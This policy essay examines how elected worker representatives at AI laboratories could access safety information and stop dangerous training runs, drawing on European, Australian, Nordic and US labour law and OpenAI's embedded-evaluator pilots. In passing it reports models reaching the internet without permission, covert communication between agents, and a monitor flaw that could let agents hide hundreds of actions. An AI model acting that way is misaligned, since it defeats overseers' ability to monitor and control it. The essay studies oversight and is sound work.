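A small laboratory may not have enough employees who want to sit on a works council, especially when everyone there joined to do research. The German works council at the 60-person laboratory would need five members, or one employee in 12. If Anthropic's whole workforce were at one German site, its council would have 31 members, or one employee in 171.

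The work also takes time. Each French committee member at a firm with 50 to 74 staff can spend 18 paid hours a month on the role. Four members could therefore use 72 hours, which is nearly half of one full-time job but less than 1% of the laboratory's working time. Those hours are harder to spare if the best representative is also the only engineer who can keep the training cluster running, because the laboratory loses her for about an eighth of her month.

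German employers complain about this cost even at larger firms. dpa-AFX's *Arbeitgeber* (2026) reports that in September their national federation asked for smaller works councils with fewer members released from their normal jobs. The federation also wanted employers to be able to decide urgent matters provisionally, without waiting for the council or an arbitration panel, and AI developers would probably describe many of their decisions as urgent.

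Staff at a small firm also have little anonymity. A British union that wanted to represent the 45 technical staff would need only five members to meet the current 10% test. The employer wouldn't see their names, but a founder who knows all 45 people could probably guess who they are. Candidates for election have to be named publicly, even if the ballot is secret. If only three people have read the logs of a training run, the employer could easily work out which of them complained about it.

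*Wer geht zur Betriebsratswahl?* (Behrens and Brehmer, 2026) found that turnout in works council elections falls as workplaces get larger. Turnout is higher where staff can vote for individual candidates, which German law provides for at workplaces with up to 100 employees. If the 60-person laboratory holds an election, its representative might therefore have a stronger mandate than one at a company of thousands.

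### Talking to the founder instead

Many people at a small firm would say they don't need a representative because they can talk to the founder, and sometimes they are right. If an engineer is worried about a training run and knows something the founder doesn't, she can walk over and tell him in five minutes, and going through an elected body would be no faster.

If an employee wants to stop a run but the founder has already read the logs and thinks it is safe, talking to him again adds little. There may be nobody above him except a board he controls, and he also decides her pay, her shares and whether she keeps her job. Direct access to the founder can serve much of the purpose of an information right and part of the purpose of a consultation right, as long as he is willing to listen. It can't replace a power to stop the run, because she would still have to persuade a founder who wants it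 to continue.

In 2024, 21% of employees in the EU had neither formal representation nor workplace meetings where they could give their views, according to The Brussels Times' *EU workforce grows, but representation gaps and high stress remain*. That figure covers firms of all sizes, and start-ups may well do better. But founders who hold open meetings can also cancel them, and seem most likely to do so when they want to avoid questions.

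An elected colleague has some of the same problems as the engineer, since he probably also owns shares and depends on the founder for his job. At a firm of 60 people, he and the founder may sit at neighbouring desks. Somebody from outside may find it easier to disagree with the founder.

### Sweden's regional safety representatives

Swedish unions can send safety representatives from outside the firm into small workplaces. A local union branch can appoint a regional safety representative for any workplace that has no safety committee and where the union has at least one member. The regional representative covers many workplaces and has the same powers as a local one, including the power to stop dangerous work. Regional representatives also encourage staff to choose their own safety representatives.

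A founder can't sack a regional representative or withhold her shares. She can also build up experience that nobody at a single small firm would have. Kaj Frick and David Walters, in *Worker Representation on Health and Safety in Small Enterprises* (1998), judged the system favourably and thought other countries could learn from it. But an experienced visitor can quickly recognise the hazards in most small businesses, such as an unguarded machine, whereas a visitor to an AI laboratory might learn nothing about its hazards from watching people type.

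The arrangement also leaves gaps. Many start-ups may not have even the one union member it requires. Workplaces with 50 or more employees must have a safety committee, and a regional representative can't cover a workplace that has a committee. A 30-person laboratory could therefore have a regional representative, but the 60-person laboratory would normally have to rely on its own staff.

Sweden's overall coverage is also unremarkable. EU-OSHA found that 27% of Swedish workplaces had no worker representation, against 31% across the EU and 7% in Norway. Some Swedish respondents may have forgotten about their regional representative, so the survey probably understates the system's reach, but such forgetting would also suggest that the representative rarely visits.

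For AI, the union would have to find somebody who can read training logs, and such people are expensive. OpenAI's UK staff cost an average of £2.3 million each in 2025, mostly in salaries and share awards, according to Ingham. A union couldn't match that, so it would need people who care enough about the work to accept far less. It would also make sense to share each of them among several laboratories.

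### Sharing a representative between competitors

Ten laboratories of 60 people could share several representatives. If they pooled the 72 hours a month that French law already allows each laboratory's committee members, they would have enough time for nearly five full-time jobs. A representative who worked only for staff and owned no shares in any of the firms would have less to lose by stopping a run than an employee would. She might also recognise an odd pattern in one laboratory's logs that had preceded an accident at another.

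The laboratories would object that the representative was carrying their secrets to competitors. This objection is serious but not always decisive, because auditors and law firms already work for rival companies under duties of confidentiality. To stop the engineer's run, the representative would need to know that the model was probing the network and that nobody could explain why. She wouldn't need to know how the laboratory had trained it, which is what a competitor would most want to learn.

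A representative shared between laboratories would find it harder to maintain confidentiality when the danger lies in the method itself. Suppose she learns that one laboratory has switched to a model design that is difficult to monitor, and then hears staff at another discussing whether to do the same. Even a vague warning might reveal what the first laboratory is doing. If she helped the two agree not to use the design, the agreement might also breach competition law. A shared representative therefore looks more useful for dealing with incidents than for influencing what laboratories choose to build.

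She also couldn't be at every laboratory at once, so each would still need a local contact who could see the logs at night and call her. That contact would need access to much the same information as an elected representative, but wouldn't have to issue the order to stop, and the founder might never learn who had called her.

Australia's model safety act, which most of the country has adopted, already allows something close to this. Several businesses and their workers can agree to form a shared work group, which elects a representative from among its members. The representative would be an employee of one of the laboratories, so the others would have even more reason to worry about secrets. Any party can also withdraw by giving reasonable written notice, so a laboratory could leave because it feared a leak or because the representative had just stopped one of its training runs. The Swedish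 system avoids this problem because the union appoints the representative and the employer has no say.

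## What representatives may know and must keep confidential

A representative needs information that AI developers keep from competitors, the public and often most of their own staff to judge whether a training run is dangerous. European law already lets elected representatives see company secrets if they keep them confidential. But legislators wrote those rules mainly for redundancies and reorganisations, so the rules cover decisions about AI models poorly.

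### What a representative needs, and when

To decide whether the engineer or her manager is right about the training run, the representative would need more than the logs:

- *Evaluation results* from tests of what the model can do, including a note of the tests that nobody ran.
- *Incident reports*, which would show whether this model or an earlier one has done the same thing before.
- *The safety case*, the developer's written argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. He could then check whether the logs contradict it.
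- *Planned dates*, such as when the run will grow and when staff will start using the model.
- *Dissenting views*, preferably in the dissenters' own words, because a summary for executives may leave out the engineer who disagreed with it.

Representatives need this information while the decision is still open. An incident report is useful for hours or days, while planned dates need to come weeks ahead so that representatives have time to read everything else. Waiting until release would be too late for many of the worst risks. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect companies to use the most advanced systems internally before anybody outside has access. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose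 much earlier in development. Apollo's business is evaluating models and it wants access during development, but the timing of the break-in supports its argument.

OpenAI took days to connect its own models with that break-in, so an information right would have been little help in the final week, though it might have helped earlier. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, models in training had found a way to reach the internet without permission about two months before. A team at OpenAI had also noticed communication between agents that were supposed to be working separately. If that account is right, staff had the warning signs, and a representative who received incident reports could have asked about them in May or June.

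### What European law provides

The European Union's *Directive 2002/14/EC* (2002) sets minimum rights to information and consultation within each member state. *Directive (EU) 2025/2450* (2025) recently revised a separate law on European Works Councils, which represent staff of multinationals across borders. Germany's *Works Constitution Act* (2001) goes further than either EU law. It gives rights to the works council and to an economic committee, a small group that the council appoints in companies with more than 100 employees to discuss the business with management.

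| | 2002 directive | European Works Councils, as revised in 2025 | German act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the employer must disclose | How the business and its jobs are likely to develop, and plans for substantial changes to work organisation or contracts | Plans likely to have substantial effects on staff across borders | To the works council, whatever it needs for its legal tasks; to the economic committee, finances, investment and production plans |
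| When it may withhold | If disclosure would seriously harm the business or be prejudicial to it | If disclosure would seriously harm how the business functions | No exception for secrets from the works council; from the economic committee, if disclosure would endanger trade secrets |
| Who reviews a refusal | A court or public authority | A court or, in some cases, a public authority, quickly enough for the rights to work | A labour court, or a conciliation committee for the economic committee |
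| Which experts may help | National law decides | Those the company and staff agree on | Those the employer agrees to, though the act presumes a need for one when the council must assess the use of AI |
| What follows a leak | Penalties under national law | Penalties under national law | Up to a year in prison or a fine; up to two years if the leak was for gain or meant to cause harm |

Under the 2002 directive, a representative can't reveal what the employer has expressly given him in confidence, even after leaving office. Article 6 lets countries make an exception for employees and outsiders who are themselves bound to secrecy. At an AI developer, such an exception could let the representative discuss the logs with engineers who had already read them. In Sweden, the employer can negotiate confidentiality with staff representatives, according to worker-participation.eu, a site run by the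 European Trade Union Institute. Britain has kept its version of the rules since leaving the EU. A representative there can ask the Central Arbitration Committee to rule on whether an employer's demand for secrecy or refusal to share information is justified.

Under the European Union's *Directive 2009/38/EC* (2009), management could require representatives to keep secret anything it expressly gave them in confidence. The 2025 revision makes this power harder to abuse by requiring management to have a legitimate interest in secrecy, explain its reasons and, where possible, say how long the secrecy will last. Management must also give reasons for withholding information, and countries may require it to get permission first. Members of a European Commission expert group on the new rules discussed why it is better to share sensitive information in confidence than to withhold it.

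Under the revision, representatives must also receive enough information to assess a plan in depth, and early enough to give their opinion before management decides. If they respond within a reasonable time, management must give them a written answer with reasons before it goes ahead. Countries must back these duties with fines that take account of the company's turnover. This is a fairly good template for how an AI developer could consult its staff about a new model.

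The European Works Councils directive probably doesn't cover the decision to train an AI model. Its preamble excludes ordinary operational decisions, and its examples of decisions that count include redundancies and moving production. Management could plausibly call even a dangerous training run an ordinary operational decision. The rules also apply only to multinationals with more than 1,000 employees, as Arendt's *New directive on European Works Councils* explains. Most of them will not take effect until January 2029, according to Mondaq's *New directive on European Works Councils*.

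German law has a different gap. The works council can insist on seeing secrets, but only for its own tasks, which mostly concern how staff work. The economic committee has a right to hear about production plans and new production methods, which could well include a planned model, but the employer can refuse to share this information on grounds of trade secrecy. An AI developer would presumably claim that nearly everything about its next model was a trade secret. If the council disputes the refusal, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides, which might take weeks.

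Other parts of the German act would be worth copying. When the works council needs help understanding something, the employer must make knowledgeable employees available and take the council's suggestions into account when choosing them. A representative could then ask to hear from the engineer herself. The 2021 amendment, which presumes that the council needs an expert on AI, was aimed at companies that buy AI tools, but it would also help a representative at a company that makes them.

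German law punishes representatives more harshly than employers, though. A representative who leaks a secret risks prison, whereas an employer that withholds information from the economic committee risks a fine of at most €10,000, which would matter little even to a small AI laboratory.

### Cleared committees and the ban at GCHQ

In Germany, staff have elected representatives even at some government employers whose secrets are at least as sensitive as an AI developer's. When a federal agency must involve its staff council in a matter classified as confidential or higher, a committee takes the council's place. The committee has at most one member from each group of staff on the council, such as civil servants and other employees, so it often has only two members, and each must hold the right security clearance.

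If the committee and the agency disagree on a matter that would normally go to arbitration, the arbitrators must be cleared too. The person who reviews a refusal usually has to see the secret, a problem AI developers would also face. The law also bars staff meetings from discussing the classified matter. The agency's highest authority can withhold documents even from the cleared committee if disclosure would harm the country, but it must justify this if the dispute goes to court.

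This arrangement shows that secrecy and elected representation can coexist, although the committee deals with matters such as staffing and working conditions, not whether an intelligence operation should go ahead. An AI developer would also need someone to vet candidates. If the company did this alone, it could refuse to clear anyone it disliked and so choose its staff's representatives.

In January 1984, Margaret Thatcher's government banned trade unions at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. It offered staff £1,000 each to accept the new terms, and the agency later dismissed 14 who refused to give up their union membership. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that staff would normally have had a right to be consulted before such a change, but it upheld the ban on national security grounds because ministers feared that consultation would itself provoke strikes.

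The government's main complaint was about disruption, not leaks. Strikes between 1979 and 1981 had interrupted the agency's work, and ministers thought no union should be able to do that again. The unions offered to promise not to disrupt the work, but Thatcher refused. In May 1997 Tony Blair's new government restored the right to join a union, on terms that ruled out disruptive industrial action.

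The GCHQ settlement suggests that a union can exist in one of the most secretive workplaces in the country. But the union returned by giving up the power to interrupt work, so an AI developer could cite GCHQ as a precedent for granting representation while refusing any power to stop a run.

### What OpenAI shows its outside assessors

The most recent evidence of what an AI developer will share concerns outside evaluators rather than elected staff. In September, after Anthropic promised to admit independent evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would give such evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first four as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models.

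The assessors get a good part of what an elected representative would need:

| What a representative needs | What OpenAI gives the assessors |
|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Selected results and transcripts of earlier tests |
| Incident reports | Monitoring records and flagged behaviour, for agreed models and training runs |
| The safety case | Supporting documents, for Transluce |
| Planned dates | Not on OpenAI's published list of what it shares |
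| Dissenting views | Conversations with staff whom OpenAI has approved |

OpenAI also shares source code, training data and intermediate versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI would therefore find it hard to argue that its secrets are too sensitive for anybody outside the usual teams to see.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that the team can examine only agreed models, periods and questions. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*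 reports that Apollo can suggest staff to interview, but OpenAI chooses them.

Under the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo also can't publish information from its conversations with those staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out similar terms for a six-week project starting in December. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. However, Transluce gives its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes over access to the same committee. Transluce takes no payment and will report publicly which of its requests OpenAI refused.

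These terms improve on an earlier trial. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI escorted them on site and lent them devices that never left the building. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The evaluators still found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors.

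Critics say the new programme still falls well short of Altman's promise, and on access they are clearly right. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

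Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that METR had proposed that evaluators should ideally have much the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged that its agreement with METR was narrower than that. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. thezvi welcomed the assessments but noted that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

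An elected representative would have some advantages over the assessors. He already works at the company, so he would normally have Slack access, and the engineer could tell him about the logs informally. He would also still be there after the six weeks or four months ended. But he might have no board committee to complain to, and his employer could sack him, whereas OpenAI can't sack someone employed by Apollo.

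### Whether informed representatives would leak

Developers could object that every additional person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely, and that staff don't elect representatives for their discretion. A representative also reports to the staff who elected him and perhaps to a union that campaigns against the company. CNA reports that AI companies already worry about outside evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals.

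Confidential information has leaked through worker representatives. At the Danish bank RealDanmark, a staff-elected board member told the head of his union about a planned merger. The union leader told colleagues, one of whom used the information to buy shares. In 2005 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such a board member may pass on inside information only if doing so is closely linked to his duties and strictly necessary for them. The same risk would arise at Google, whose parent company has listed shares, if a representative told the union when a major model was due for release.

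The usual reply to worries about leaks is that many employees already know the secrets, which is truer of some secrets than others. In a hypothetical company where 300 people can read the training logs and only five know the design of the next model, giving two representatives access to both would add less than 1% to the number of people who could leak the logs but 40% to the number who could leak the design. This suggests that representatives should have fairly free access to logs and test results and much less access to research ideas.

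The risk of a leak also depends on how much each person knows, not just on how many people know it. Developers can limit leaks by restricting what teams share with each other, so an engineer may know how her part of a system works but little about the rest. A representative who collects reports from every team could end up knowing more than almost anyone below the executives, which would make him a better target for a competitor or a foreign intelligence service. This is a strong reason to limit what he can copy or take home, but a weaker reason to keep him uninformed, since he can judge most dangers without the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model and what a thief would most want.

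An engineer who thinks nobody inside will listen has more reason to go to a journalist, and a representative who can look into her concern gives her an alternative. Nobody seems to have measured whether letting representatives look into such concerns prevents more leaks than it causes. It would also work only if staff could speak to representatives without breaching gag clauses in their contracts.

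### How tiered access could work

Developers could reduce the risk of leaks by giving different people different amounts of information. No AI developer is known to use the illustrative scheme below. Its small cleared committee comes from German staff councils, its duty to give reasons from the 2025 directive, and its on-site devices from OpenAI's trial with METR and Redwood.

| Who | What they see | On what terms |
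|---|---|---|
| All technical staff | The number of serious incidents, rough dates of major decisions, and which requests for information management refused | Ordinary staff confidentiality |
| All elected representatives | Evaluation results, incident reports, the safety case, exact dates and written dissents | They may discuss these with staff who already know them |
| Two or three cleared representatives and an expert | Raw logs, unpatched security flaws and test access to unreleased models | On site, on company devices |
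| No representative | Model weights and the full training method | Engineers answer specific questions about them |

Management could withhold information from the cleared representatives, but it would have to give written reasons within a day. A cleared reviewer from outside the company would then decide whether the representatives could see it, and the disputed step would wait for the ruling. Otherwise management could refuse and finish the run before the reviewer ruled against it. The company also shouldn't have the final say on who gets clearance.

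The scheme, like a representative shared between laboratories, would work least well when the danger comes from the training method itself. Cleared representatives would then need at least an outline of the method, which is among the things the company would most want to protect.

Confidentiality also weakens the election, because voters can't always judge their representative's decisions. Suppose the cleared representative reads the logs of the engineer's run, questions the people involved and decides that the manager was right about the badly configured tool. The engineer asks him why he let the run continue. If the answer involves an unfixed security flaw, he can't tell her or the colleagues who voted for him, and they can't easily distinguish him from a representative who gave in to management.

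The representative could publish how many incidents he reviewed, what he asked for and what management refused. Apollo and Transluce negotiated similar rights to explain the limits of their work, and he should have them too. His colleagues could then see that he had done the work, but not whether he had judged it well. At the next election they would have to decide largely on trust whether to keep him, and the more he had learned about the run, the less of his reasoning he could show them.

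## How a representative's stop-work notice works in law

In most of Australia, an elected safety representative can tell colleagues to stop dangerous work without management's agreement. The rules come from Safe Work Australia's *Model WHS Bill* (2025), which has no force until a state or territory enacts it. Betzien, Gillman and Gamlin report in *Recent developments in work health and safety law* that every jurisdiction except Victoria has adopted it, although many have changed parts of it. Tasmania's *Work Health and Safety Act 2012* (AustLII, 2012) keeps the stop-work section almost word for word.

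Suppose an engineer at an AI developer's data centre in Tasmania has to replace a failed power unit in a rack of chips, and the cover over the live conductors is missing. Her manager still wants the rack left on, because switching it off would interrupt a training run. The law clearly covers this danger because it is to the engineer herself and not to the public.

### Election and training

The representative must belong to the engineer's work group, whose members elect him. He serves for three years, but a majority of the group can remove him sooner. If nobody stands against him, he takes office without a vote. That could easily happen in a small team, and he might then find it harder to claim that his colleagues support him.

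The representative can't order a stop until he has completed his initial training, which SafeWork NSW, the regulator in New South Wales, describes as an accredited five-day course. He chooses the course from those the regulator has approved. The employer must pay the fees and his normal wages, and must release him to attend within three months of his request. If they disagree about the timing or the cost, an inspector can decide.

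A representative who asked for training on his first day could therefore wait three months for the power to stop work. The engineer could still refuse the job herself in the meantime, because the individual right to refuse is subject to nearly the same test and requires no training.

### The direction to stop

The representative needs a "reasonable concern" that the work would expose the engineer to a serious risk to her health or safety from immediate or imminent exposure to a hazard. Live conductors within her reach would be enough, and he doesn't have to prove that an accident would happen.

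Only the exposure has to be close in time, not the resulting harm. Asbestos dust may cause no illness for decades, but a representative could stop a job that was about to release it. WorkSafe New Zealand's *Who can cease work?* sets out a wider test, which covers danger to the worker "or any other person". How far such wording would cover harm to the public from an AI model is a separate question.

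The risk can also be psychological, according to the regulator SafeWork NSW, which applied a similar test to the University of Technology Sydney in September 2025. The university had invited about 800 staff to meetings about the possible loss of 150 academic jobs. The day before the meetings, the regulator ordered it to halt the process because it exposed staff to a serious and imminent risk of psychological harm. Betzien and colleagues report that the regulator lifted the order after talks with the university, and they know of no earlier order of this kind against a redundancy process. Although the order came from a regulator rather than an elected representative, it shows that an imminent risk to health can arise in an office.

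Before he directs the engineer to stop, the representative must consult the employer and try to settle the matter through the workplace's agreed procedure, or through a default procedure if there is none. Anyone who speaks for the employer must be senior and competent enough to deal with the issue. If the risk is too serious and immediate for consultation to be reasonable, such as when the engineer already has her hand in the rack, he can tell her to stop first and consult the employer as soon as possible afterwards. In Victoria, which has its own law, consultation must always come first, according to WorkSafe Victoria's *Provisional improvement notices and direction to cease work*.

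Under the model act, the representative can give the direction orally, as long as the employer is told. In Queensland, the representative must normally give written notice, as WorkSafe Queensland's *Ceasing unsafe work* explains. A written record helps whoever later has to judge the stop. Pappers' *Skyddsombudsstopp enligt 6 kap 7 § arbetsmiljölagen* (2024), a form from the Swedish paper workers' union, has spaces for the task, the danger, what could happen if work continued, and a suggested remedy. The representative also records whether they spoke to management first, and management's position and reasons.

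The direction applies to the workers, not the employer. The representative can tell the engineer to leave the rack alone, but he can't order anyone to switch it off. He can normally direct only members of his own work group, so a manager could ask somebody from another group to do the job. The representative could then step in only if that group's own representative was unavailable and either the risk was serious and immediate or a member of that group had asked for his help.

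The stop-work section sets no penalty for a manager who tells the engineer to carry on. But a manager who threatens her or the representative to make them back down commits an offence under another part of the act. The employer still has its general duty to keep her safe, and it would be in a very bad position if she were hurt after a representative had told her to stop.

### Other work and pay

The engineer must remain available for other suitable work while the job is stopped. The employer can assign her such work, at the same site or elsewhere, if it is safe and appropriate for her. Unless she unreasonably refuses it, the stop doesn't break the continuity of her employment, which can affect entitlements such as leave.

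The representative keeps his normal pay for time he spends on the role, but the model act's stop-work sections don't cover the engineer's pay. Australia's Fair Work Act 2009 forbids employers to pay staff for time spent on industrial action. Refusing to work doesn't count as industrial action if the employee has a reasonable concern about an imminent risk to her own health or safety and hasn't unreasonably refused other available work. In that case the employer may pay her, and her contract will usually determine whether it must. An engineer at a data centre will probably have plenty of other work, so the question of pay for idle time may not arise.

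### The inspector's visit

The representative, the employer or the engineer can ask the regulator to send an inspector. The model act sets no deadline for the visit. In Victoria, if there is an immediate threat, the regulator must make sure an inspector attends as soon as possible.

An inspector who agrees that the conductors are dangerous can issue a prohibition notice, which does bind the employer and forbids the activity until the inspector is satisfied that the danger is gone. The employer would probably switch off the rack, have an electrician refit the cover and resume work the same day.

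If the inspector finds that the conductors were dead, the engineer goes back to the job. The representative isn't personally liable for an honest mistake. Someone harmed by the stop, such as the employer, can ask a court or tribunal to disqualify the representative, but must show that he used the power for an improper purpose or misused information he obtained in the role. Stopping the job to win a pay dispute would presumably be grounds for disqualification, but misreading a voltage meter would not.

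The model act is rather vague about how a stop ends. The inspector comes to help resolve the issue and doesn't formally confirm or cancel the representative's direction. If the inspector issued no notice, a representative who still thought the job was dangerous could continue to disagree, but would struggle to show that the concern was still reasonable.

### Improvement notices

A representative can use a provisional improvement notice for less urgent breaches. Suppose the cover is back on, but the data centre still has no safe procedure for working on live racks. The representative can issue a notice if he reasonably believes that the employer is breaking the act, or has broken it and will probably do so again. He needs the same training as for a stop and must consult first, even in an emergency.

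The notice must be in writing, identify the provision concerned, briefly explain how the employer is breaching it and set a deadline at least eight days away. The representative can recommend a remedy, but the employer may choose a different one. The employer must also display a copy near the affected work, so colleagues will know that the representative has issued it.

The employer then has seven days to ask for an inspector to review the notice. The request suspends the notice until the review is finished. The inspector can confirm the notice, change it or cancel it. If the inspector confirms it, with or without changes, it takes effect as the inspector's own improvement notice. An employer that neither complies nor asks for a review commits an offence.

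A representative can also use an improvement notice when an employer withholds information. Employers must let him see what they know about hazards that affect his group, so refusing is a breach. WorkSafe Victoria's examples of what a notice can cover include a failure to consult staff or their representatives. If the manager refused to share the results of electrical tests, the representative could issue a notice about the refusal before anyone knew whether the racks were dangerous. He couldn't do this if an inspector had already issued a notice on the same matter or decided against one.

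### Sweden, Norway, Finland and Ontario

Other countries give representatives similar powers to stop work. These powers differ mainly in how many people must agree and who decides when work can resume.

| | Trigger | Who may act | Is one person enough? | How long the stop lasts | Who rules | Liability for a mistaken stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Immediate and serious danger to a worker's life or health that the employer doesn't remove at once | Safety representative | Yes | Until the authority rules or the sides agree | Work environment authority | None for the representative |
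| Norway | Immediate danger to workers' life or health that nobody can promptly avert in another way | Safety representative | Yes | Until the authority rules or the danger is gone | Labour inspection authority | None for the representative |
| Finland | Immediate and serious danger to a worker's life or health | Safety representative, for the workers he or she represents | Yes | Until the danger is gone | Safety authority, if the sides disagree | Probably none unless the representative was at fault |
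| Ontario | A breach of safety law that endangers a worker, where delay could make the danger serious | Trained members of the joint safety committee | Normally no | Until the members who ordered it, or an inspector, cancel it | Government inspector, if the members disagree | None for acts in good faith, but reckless use can cost a member the power |

Under the Swedish statute, published by Regeringskansliet (the Government Offices), a representative can stop solitary work when safety requires it, even if the danger isn't immediate. The representative can also stop work that violates a ban the authority has already imposed, which gives the authority someone on site to enforce its decisions.

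Colleagues who stop work because the representative tells them to don't necessarily share his protection. *Skyddsombudets rättigheter*, a guide from Sweden's trade union confederation, LO, says they could face legal consequences if he had no good grounds for the stop. LO represents workers, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate this risk.

In Ontario, a committee member who represents workers must first ask a supervisor to investigate. If that doesn't settle the matter, the member asks a member who represents the employer to do so, and the two can order a stop only if both find the work dangerous. If they disagree, either can call an inspector, but the work may continue in the meantime. The employer's side therefore has considerable influence over whether work stops.

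An Ontario employer can give up this safeguard by telling the committee in writing that one member may act alone. The province's labour board can also impose this rule on an employer if the usual procedure isn't protecting its workers. An AI developer that wanted to give its representatives a real stop-work power could adopt the voluntary version without waiting for the law to change.

### Why the bar is low

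In Sweden and Norway, a representative can stop work before anyone has proved that it is dangerous, and an outside authority then decides whether it should resume. Australia's arrangement is similar, but its inspectors don't formally rule on the stop itself. The representative needs only enough evidence to justify a short interruption and doesn't have to decide whether the work is acceptable in the longer run.

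A representative's stop-work notice works only if the outside ruling comes quickly. Suppose that stopping work in the data centre costs $50,000 a day and that an accident would do harm equivalent to $5 million. If an inspector rules within a day, the stop is worth its cost whenever the chance of an accident is above 1%. If the ruling takes 20 days, the stop costs $1 million, and the chance has to be above 20%. These illustrative figures assume that the stop would prevent the accident, but they show why a slow ruling makes it harder to justify a stop on thin evidence.

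A quick ruling also helps the representative, who may otherwise have to defend his decision to impatient colleagues for weeks. If the authority agrees with him, management can no longer blame him for the delay, and if it disagrees, the company has lost only a day of work.

### How often representatives stop work

A low bar could encourage representatives to stop work too often. The best recent official figures are in *Årsredovisning 2025*, the annual report of Arbetsmiljöverket, Sweden's work environment authority. They cover stops that employers disputed and referred to the authority, as well as requests for intervention. Representatives can request intervention when an employer hasn't dealt with a problem to their satisfaction, and work continues while the authority considers the request.

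| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops referred to the authority | 103 | 103 | 90 | 76 | 112 |
| Inspections after those stops | 62 | 47 | 39 | 31 | 51 |
| Requests for intervention | 606 | 485 | 523 | 424 | 469 |
| Inspections after those requests | 367 | 322 | 338 | 375 | 387 |

Disputed stops are rare. Sweden has more than five million people in work, so the 2025 total is fewer than one disputed stop for every 40,000 workers. That total was still the highest in the five years, and the 2021 figure included 30 stops connected with Covid. Representatives asked the authority to intervene about four times as often as employers referred a stop to it.

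The true number of stops must be higher, because an employer who agrees with the representative has no need to call the authority, but nobody knows how much higher. Low figures could mean that representatives use the power carefully, that they are afraid to use it, or that employers usually give in, and the counts don't show which.

About half of the 2025 cases came from health and social care or education. Across all industries, the most common reasons were threats or violence, and problems with the indoor environment. The law is therefore used well beyond factories and building sites, including in schools and care homes, where the danger may be a violent pupil or bad air.

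Arbetsmiljöverket doesn't publish how often it upholds a stop. It says that in many cases it makes no decision because it gets the two sides to work out their own solution together. In others it decides from documents and phone calls, without a visit. A success rate would therefore cover only the disputes the two sides couldn't settle, and it could be low even if most stops were justified.

Australia has no comparable national count. The model act doesn't require anyone to report a direction to the regulator, and many stops probably end when someone fixes the problem. According to Betzien and colleagues, employers in New South Wales must now notify the regulator when they receive a provisional improvement notice, so better figures may eventually exist, at least for those notices.

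### Britain and the United States

Most of the large Western AI developers have their headquarters in the United States, and Google DeepMind's is in London. Neither the United States nor Britain gives representatives a general power to stop work. British safety representatives can inspect a workplace and investigate hazards, but they can't order anyone to stop. British law protects workers who leave or refuse to return because of a danger they reasonably believe to be serious and imminent.

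American law also relies on workers to protect themselves. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), two maintenance workers at an Ohio factory had refused to step onto a wire-mesh screen high above the floor. A colleague had fallen through it to his death less than two weeks earlier. Whirlpool sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and put reprimands in their files.

The Supreme Court sided with the workers and upheld a Labor Department rule that protects people who refuse a task in good faith because they reasonably fear death or serious injury. The rule applies only when they have no reasonable alternative and too little time to remove the danger through the usual channels, such as an inspection. The Court noted that the rule doesn't require employers to pay people for work they refuse.

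Workers who act together can have wider protection. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), seven machine-shop workers in Baltimore walked out on a bitterly cold day after the furnace broke, and the company dismissed them. They had no union and hadn't made a specific demand before leaving. The Supreme Court held that the law protected them anyway, whether or not walking out was sensible. Workers who walked out over an unsafe data centre could have the same protection, unless they count as supervisors or managers.

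A union's contract may forbid strikes, and members who walk out can then lose their legal protection. Under the Labor Management Relations Act of 1947, however, people who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous" working conditions aren't on strike. In *Gateway Coal v. United Mine Workers* (1974), miners had refused to work under foremen who had falsified records of the airflow underground. The Supreme Court held that a union relying on this exception to a no-strike duty must have objective evidence of the danger, not just a sincere belief. The Australian test, which requires a representative to have a reasonable concern, would be much easier to meet.

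American workers may also have to wait years to find out whether they were within their rights. The Baltimore machinists waited more than three years for the Supreme Court's ruling, and the Whirlpool workers more than five. Most disputes end sooner, in lower courts or agencies, but workers still have to take the risk before they get a ruling.

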